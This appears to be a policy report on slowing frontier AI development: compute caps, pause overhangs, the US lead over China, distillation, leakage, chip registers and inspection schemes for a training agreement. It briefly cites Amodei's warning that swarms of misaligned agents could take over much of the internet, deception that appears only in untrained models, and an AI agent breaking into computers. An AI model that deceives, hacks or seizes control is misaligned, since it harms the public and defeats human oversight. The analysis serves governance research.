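| Research during the freeze | Time to a tenfold gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Research effort keeps tripling every year | 2.1 years |
| Only better AI adds to research effort | About 3.5 years |
| Research effort stops growing | About 8 years |

The 2.1-year figure in the frozen-compute example therefore assumes that developers keep putting much more into research while their training runs stay the same size.

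The 9 per cent figure is a rough calculation from AI engineers' reports of their own productivity, and Cunningham's group thinks it has been rising. The threshold is just as uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates that doubling research effort multiplies efficiency by between 2^1.2 and 2^1.9, whereas Cunningham's calculation uses a factor of only 2. At the top of that range, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent a point, and better AI alone would already be enough to accelerate progress.

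Even then, the acceleration might not last. AI helps most with work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster. Suppose two necessary parts of training each take half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The whole run then needs 55 per cent as much compute as before, and further gains in that part cannot bring the total below 50 per cent. Progress would slow again until AI or people improved the other part.

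### A cap on runs or on all research

Denain and Wu found that most research compute does not go to final training runs, so a cap on single runs would leave most of it untouched. Developers could run more experiments below the cap and use more AI to help with research. OpenAI was already using more AI to help with research in July 2026, when it reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

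Such a cap might even make research easier. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the useful quantity is

number of near-frontier experiments = research compute / compute used to train a frontier model

If a developer's research compute and the size of the largest training runs grow at the same rate, the number of full-scale experiments it can run stays the same. A cap on training runs would change this. Suppose a government caps runs at 10^26 FLOP and a developer has 10^27 FLOP a year for research, enough for ten full-scale experiments. If its research compute then grows fivefold, it can run 50. Without the cap, the largest runs would have grown too, and it might still be running ten. With more experiments, efficiency could grow faster than before, which would offset part of the cap's effect.

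A limit on all R&D compute would close this route, because experiments and AI systems that help with research would all count toward the same total. Developers could still hire more people, which would help a lot if σ is 2.58 and very little if it is zero. This limit would probably slow capability growth much more than a cap on training runs, but officials would have to monitor thousands of small jobs instead of a few very large ones.

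### Would a pause only store up a jump?

If developers keep buying chips and improving their methods during a pause, they can use all of it as soon as the pause ends. Critics of pauses call this stock of unused chips and ideas an overhang. In the example above, compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so after two years a developer would have 25 times the compute and methods 9 times as efficient. Its next model could use 225 times the effective compute of its last. Capabilities would return to the old trend in one step, and safety researchers would never have seen the models in between.

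If developers fully catch up after a pause, it delays only the abilities they would have reached during it. A two-year pause would delay a dangerous ability that was one year away by one year. If the ability was three years away, the pause would not delay it at all, and developers would approach it more abruptly.

The catch-up may not be complete, however. Companies buy chips because they expect to make money with them, so they might order fewer if they could not train larger models. Efficiency might also grow more slowly without larger training runs. The size of the jump and the remaining delay depend on both chip orders and efficiency growth.

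| Growth per year during a two-year pause | Jump in effective compute afterwards | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chips 5×, efficiency 3× | 225-fold | None |
| Chips 2×, efficiency 3× | 36-fold | 8 months |
| Chips 2×, efficiency 1.5× | 9-fold | 14 months |
| Neither grows | None | 2 years |

Chip orders would probably not fall quickly, because developers have long contracts and need chips to serve customers. A short pause would therefore end before production had adjusted, but it would also leave less time for gains to accumulate. Even at the full growth rate of 15 times a year, a 90-day pause would allow slightly less than a doubling.

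The jump also assumes that developers would use everything at once. A run 25 times larger than any before it would be an engineering risk, so a careful company might work up to it. A government could require this by raising the limit in stages. Going from 1 to 225 by no more than threefold at a time would take five steps, and evaluators could test the models at each one.

A delay may be worthwhile even if capabilities later return to the old trend, because the safety research that Amodei wants time for would not be lost when training resumed. Whether that research would make up for a more sudden advance depends on how much of it researchers can do without the stronger models. They can fix known software flaws in advance, but they may not be able to study a kind of deception that appears only in models nobody has trained yet.

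## Could a slowdown hold across countries?

A slowdown gives safety researchers more time only if developers it doesn't cover don't reach the dangerous abilities first. A law binds developers only where it applies, so if the United States stopped its companies from training models for a year, Chinese companies could keep training and might end the year in the lead.

### How much delay can one country cause?

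Suppose the leading country stops for m months. The follower is k months behind, meaning that it needs k months to match the leader's best model, and it carries on at its usual pace. If m is smaller than k, the leader restarts before the follower arrives, and every later ability appears about m months late. If m is larger than k, the follower reaches the old frontier after k months and pushes it forward from there. Later abilities then appear k months late, however long the leader waits. So

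delay to the world frontier ≤ the smaller of m and k

The delay can be shorter than this, because the leader may collect chips and better methods during the pause and catch up afterwards. With a follower seven months behind, and no catching up, the results are:

| Leader stops for | 3 months | 7 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to the world frontier | 3 months | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
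| Leader's position afterwards | 4 months ahead | Level | 5 months behind | 17 months behind |

After the seventh month, the leader gives up its position without gaining any further delay. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei accepts that democratic countries can slow down only as far as their lead allows.

In September, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over much of the internet. Suppose American developers would have reached that point after nine months and Chinese developers seven months later. An American halt could then delay the danger by at most seven months, which is less than the extra year or two he wants for safety research.

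### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI compares countries on its Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham's group used. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Other estimates are similar. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. NDTV reports that AISI found leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months and quotes David Sacks's figure of six to nine. AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* predicts a gap of three to six months.

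Most of these estimates measure how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best. The bound above depends on how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. The two are equal only if both countries advance at the same speed. Models also improve in jumps from one release to the next, so the estimate depends on which pair of models an analyst compares. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines through each country's results and measure the distance between them.

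Public release dates probably understate the American lead. ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. It adds about two months to the gap to account for this, which would bring it to about nine months.

### What if the follower needs the leader?

The bound assumes that the follower's progress doesn't depend on the leader's. Chinese developers are talented, but they also use American chips, read American research and train on the outputs of American models. They would have less to copy if American progress stopped.

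The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to measure the American lead over China in AI, according to ChinaTalk. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on the past relationship between compute and capability, IFP concluded that this advantage alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that Chinese developers make up about half of that through distillation, leaving a lead of 6.5 months. The evidence on distillation is thin, and IFP relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model.

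If IFP is right, Chinese developers would need between 6.5 and 13 months to catch up with American models once American development stopped. They could keep learning from American models already on sale, but would have less left to learn as they caught up. A unilateral American halt could therefore delay progress at the world frontier by up to about a year, nearly twice what the simple calculation gives.

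The same figures can be used to estimate how much of the lead a partial slowdown would use up. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling of compute adds about 3.25 months of lead (13/4). American developers that gave up half their compute would eventually lose 3.25 months. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of compute devoted to capabilities falls from 66 to 20 per cent, a cut by a factor of 3.3 that would shorten the lead by about 5.6 months. That is most of a 6.5-month lead, though Chinese developers would also gain less from distillation as the gap closed. ChinaTalk concludes that such restrictions would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it, and that the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement.

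If American companies waited an extra six months to release each new model, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy it. The gap between their best models, including unreleased ones, might stay the same or even grow.

Copying may already be getting harder. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence shows its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. But resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell the conversations as training data. Customers of a coding model also have to be able to see the files it edits and the commands it runs, so a rival can learn from those even if the reasoning is hidden.

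Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that distillation doesn't fully explain Chinese progress, because it can improve a model only so much and Chinese laboratories have made real innovations of their own. The more of their progress comes from those innovations, the closer the limit on a unilateral delay is to 6.5 months, rather than 13.

### Leakage

A slowdown at home can also speed up development abroad. Economists who study climate policy call this leakage:

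leakage = extra development abroad caused by the rule / reduction at home

If a rule cuts training compute at home by 100 units and foreign developers respond by adding 30, leakage is 30 per cent and the world total falls by 70. Growth abroad that would have happened anyway does not count as leakage, although it also helps foreign developers catch up.

Training is easy to move because a developer can rent chips in another country. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025, where their company had rented about 300 servers. Sending the training data over the internet could have taken months, so each engineer carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives. They planned to fly home with the finished model. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and Tencent rents from Oracle. If the United States were the only country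 to restrict training, American developers could also train abroad, although Congress could write a law that applied to American companies there too.

Governments can close some of these routes. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits for AI chip exports, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

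Researchers can also move between countries. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing share of them stay there to work. A long American pause might persuade some of those who left to return. But if researchers cannot replace compute, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, those who returned would be less useful in a country short of chips.

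Foreign rivals could also win customers and use the revenue to train larger models, but China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. ChinaTalk doubts that these companies would gain much of the revenue American developers lost. Many customers would probably keep using the best existing American model, which would still be available.

Chips that American developers did not buy could also go abroad. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell them to other buyers, and if prices fell, foreign developers could buy more. Export controls limit this leakage to China but not to other countries. Nobody has measured leakage from AI rules, partly because no country has imposed a rule strict enough to cause much of it.

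### Do a large market's rules spread abroad?

Strict rules sometimes spread to other countries. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect, because of the EU's influence on data protection and on products such as chemicals. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) asked whether the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, would have this effect. They expected some companies to follow the European rules everywhere, because one version of a product is cheaper than two, and some foreign governments to copy the law. They thought large American companies were especially likely to follow the rules everywhere for products the Act classes as high-risk.

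Whether a slowdown could hold across countries depends largely on how early in development a company would have to make separate versions of a model. A company can cheaply change a chatbot's filters for one country, but training two separate models from the start would double its largest expenses.

Suppose a new model would bring in $20 billion a year, $4 billion of it from a country with strict rules. If that country requires a $100 million safety test before sale, the developer will run the test, and customers everywhere get a tested model. If the country instead requires a three-month wait, the developer loses $1 billion by waiting only there and $5 billion by waiting everywhere, so it will delay the release only in that country.

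A country's rules on sales reach developers abroad because its customers stay where they are. A developer that wants to sell to them must comply, wherever it trained the model. A rule that covers only training within the country's borders gives the developer a reason to train elsewhere.

A government can reach training done abroad by making a training rule a condition of sale. Under the EU AI Act's recitals, for instance, developers that sell in the EU should have a copyright policy regardless of where they trained their models. A cap on training compute written this way would still do little to limit training abroad. If a country banned the sale of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a developer could sell a smaller model there and the larger one everywhere else. It could also use the larger model internally without selling it.

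Neither the United States nor China can rely much on this effect to restrain the other. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said the company refuses access from China and to any company majority-owned by Chinese entities. The United States can threaten Chinese developers' supply of chips, but it can't threaten them with the loss of a market as valuable to them as Europe is to Anthropic, and many of them give their models away.

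### Why chips make AI easier to control

Governments have never been good at stopping people from copying software, but training a frontier model also takes a great deal of hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make compute useful to regulators: officials can detect large amounts of it, count it and deny it to particular users, and only a few companies supply the best chips.

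ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture most of the leading AI processors, and three companies make nearly all of the fast memory those processors need. The US and Dutch governments have kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16 per cent of the AI chips that Huawei produced this year used Chinese-made memory. The rest relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

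Published comparisons of American and Chinese compute look contradictory because they measure different things.

| What the comparison covers | American compute as a multiple of Chinese |
|---|---|
| AI supercomputers in Epoch AI's 2025 list (about 75% American, 15% Chinese, 10% elsewhere) | 5 |
| AI Futures Project's estimate for the two countries | 5 |
| Leading developers, with rented chips included (IFP) | 16 |
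| Computing power produced each year, according to 80,000 Hours | About 50 |

The last row matters most for an agreement that begins with new chips. American companies and their allies supply nearly all of these chips, so a register could start with a handful of manufacturers. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to still provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027.

This advantage may shrink. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Huawei's own technology for linking chips, which has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's but is much better than what it replaced. As China builds more of its own chips, it will depend less on foreign suppliers, and outsiders will know less about how many it has. Gains in algorithmic efficiency will also weaken control over chips.

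### How could inspectors check an agreement?

Large data centres are hard to hide. A modern AI chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as 105,000 American homes. Satellite images can show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. But neither satellite images nor electricity meters show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' requests.

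*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check the training runs themselves. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a short fingerprint of the model parameters in the chip's memory. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer would hand over a record of the training run that produced those parameters, including the data and settings. Inspectors would then rerun short stretches of the training on computers that both sides trust to confirm the record, which would show how much compute the developer had used.

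Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a forbidden run occupies a share q of the registered chips and inspectors check n of them, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If a training run uses 1 per cent of a country's chips, inspectors who check 300 chips have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. For a run that uses 0.1 per cent, they would need to check about 3,000 to have the same chance. Neither number depends on how many chips the country has. But inspectors can't sample chips that are missing from the register, so Shavit also wants to track each chip from the factory onwards.

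The existing chip trade shows how hard it could be to enforce a slowdown across countries. According to 80,000 Hours, one smuggling network replaced the Nvidia labels on top AI chips with those of an invented brand. Chinese companies have also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year that fall just under the export limits, and a register limited to the best chips would miss these cards.

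*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to detect violations: security features built into the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached from outside, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If each had an even chance of catching a violation and they were fully independent, a violation would escape all six less than 2 per cent of the time. But a government that controlled both the data centre and its staff might defeat several at once. According to the report, many of the devices don't exist yet or have never been tested against a determined attacker.

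| Method | What already exists | What still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Manufacturers' sales records; export licences | An international register; finding chips already sold or smuggled |
| Power and satellite monitoring | Satellite images, grid records and heat measurements | Finding smaller sites; telling training from inference |
| Site inspections | Long experience with nuclear plants and missiles | Rules on access that protect trade secrets and security |
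| Workload checks | Company logs; basic security features in some chips | Tamper-proof records; reliable reruns of training; checks on reinforcement learning |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Legal protection in some countries | Protection that people trust in every member country |

Reinforcement learning is hard to identify with workload checks because the model spends much of a training run generating answers, which looks like ordinary inference. Inspectors would also have to find out whether those answers were being used to change the model's parameters.

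MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), depends much more on registers and inspections than on new technology. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. The treaty would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the limits harder to enforce.

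The 16-chip limit fits the cap, because 16 H100s at 25 per cent utilisation would need about eight years to perform 10^24 FLOP. A group with one small hidden cluster could therefore make little progress. But the treaty would also restrict developers well behind the frontier, since a run of that size costs only about $2.2 million at the prices used earlier. DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times as much compute. With today's technology, countries could start counting chips and opening data centres to inspectors. A milder agreement that let companies keep running large clusters for customers would need the workload checks, which are less ready.

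### What worked for ozone and nuclear weapons

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Two dozen countries signed it at first. It now has 198 parties, which have phased out nearly all of the production it covers.

The treaty gave reluctant countries several reasons to join. Developing countries got ten more years to comply, and a fund paid their extra costs. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Above all, companies could sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. They brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and the company was well placed to sell the replacements.

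Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report their own production and there are no international inspectors, but scientists can check the reports by measuring the chemicals in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, even though reported production was close to zero. Other researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted. A secret AI training run would not leave a comparable trace in the air.

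Nuclear arms control needed only two countries to begin. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, which satellites could count. It did not limit warheads, so both sides put more of them on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. A cap on training compute has the same weakness, because developers can still find ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

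Later treaties went further. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and let inspectors watch. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. But the United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Verification helped the agreements work, but it could not preserve them once relations broke down.

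| | Montreal Protocol | American–Soviet arms control | An agreement on frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties needed | A few producers at first, eventually every country | Two | The United States and China, then the countries that make chips or host data centres |
| Substitutes | Other chemicals, often from the same companies | Each side kept enough weapons to deter the other | Existing and specialised models, but nothing equal to a more capable general one |
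| Verification | Reports, checked against the air | Satellites, exchanges of data, inspections | Chips and buildings are countable; the work they do is mostly hidden |
| Commercial stakes | About 2% of DuPont's revenue | Contractors' sales; no consumer market | The main business of Anthropic and OpenAI |

As with arms control, only a few countries would need to agree at first, which is encouraging. But the commercial stakes are far higher for AI than they were for arms control or CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol succeeded in large part because its stakes were low. Access to advanced chips could make joining an AI agreement worth more than staying out, as trade restrictions did for the Montreal Protocol.

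### Where governments stood in December 2026

An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026. In September, Amodei used the phrase for his own three-step plan and linked to the letter. His last step was for democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the proposal.

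President Trump rejected it. Kumari reports that he argued the United States is ahead and must stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins". He has also called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*.

China's government rejected it too, though partly for other reasons. Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while wanting to slow China down and widen the American lead. These replies are evidence that Beijing will not accept a slowdown combined with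 tighter chip controls, but they don't show how it would respond to an offer without those controls.

The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. They held a dialogue on AI in 2024, under President Biden, and another in September 2026. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes the 2026 dialogue as the first within their regular trade negotiations. Days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

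The incident channel still needs a good deal of work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country.

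In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the US and China would advance their AI dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. A common testing method would help with any later agreement on limits. But none of the announced aims restricts training, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's modest results may be close to the most that US-China relations now allow.

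### Would an agreement favour authoritarian states?

Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads will shape the rules and norms for using it, and that democracies can lead because they have more compute. On this view, if China secretly broke an agreement to slow down, an authoritarian government could end up controlling the world's most powerful technology. Cheating might also be easier in China, where employees would take far greater risks by speaking to foreign inspectors. In the United States, journalists, courts and employees can expose a company that breaks the rules. Verification methods that rely on people would therefore constrain the United States more than China, though chip registers and monitoring devices would apply equally to both.

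The danger of cheating would depend on how quickly inspectors noticed it. Suppose the United States and China both freeze training while the United States is seven months ahead. If China secretly resumed, it would need about seven months to catch up. If inspectors discovered the violation after three months, the United States would still be four months ahead and could resume training too.

The same lead makes the freeze unattractive to China, which would be agreeing to stay in second place. China might prefer a common ceiling that it could reach before stopping, but that would erase the American lead, and a secret programme could then pull ahead within weeks. Negotiators might offer China something in return for a freeze, such as more chips for serving customers, much as the Montreal Protocol offered poorer countries money and extra time to comply. They would then have to make sure that nobody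 used those chips for training.

Some critics reject the premise that a Chinese lead would be disastrous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A slightly better model does not guarantee military dominance, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard also questions whether the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* adds that governments often see another country's defensive measures as aggression. Chip controls meant to prevent a Chinese lead could push Beijing to race harder.

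Talk of a race can also serve the people who promote it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that American technology companies have used such talk to oppose regulation since 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions would let Chinese companies get ahead. 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang described the race as very close while pushing to loosen limits on selling American chips abroad. These motives are a reason to check such claims carefully, but they don't make the claims false, and the seven-month gap comes from Epoch AI's test scores rather than from company lobbyists.

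Washington also has less power to force an agreement than its control of chips suggests. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that China can restrict exports of the rare earth metals used in missiles and drones, and that American data centres contain many Chinese components.

Amodei wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", partly so that they can slow down without falling behind. If tighter controls on chips and distillation widened that lead to 13 months, the United States could delay the world frontier by up to 13 months on its own. A longer delay would need China's consent, and Chinese critics cite those controls as a reason to refuse.
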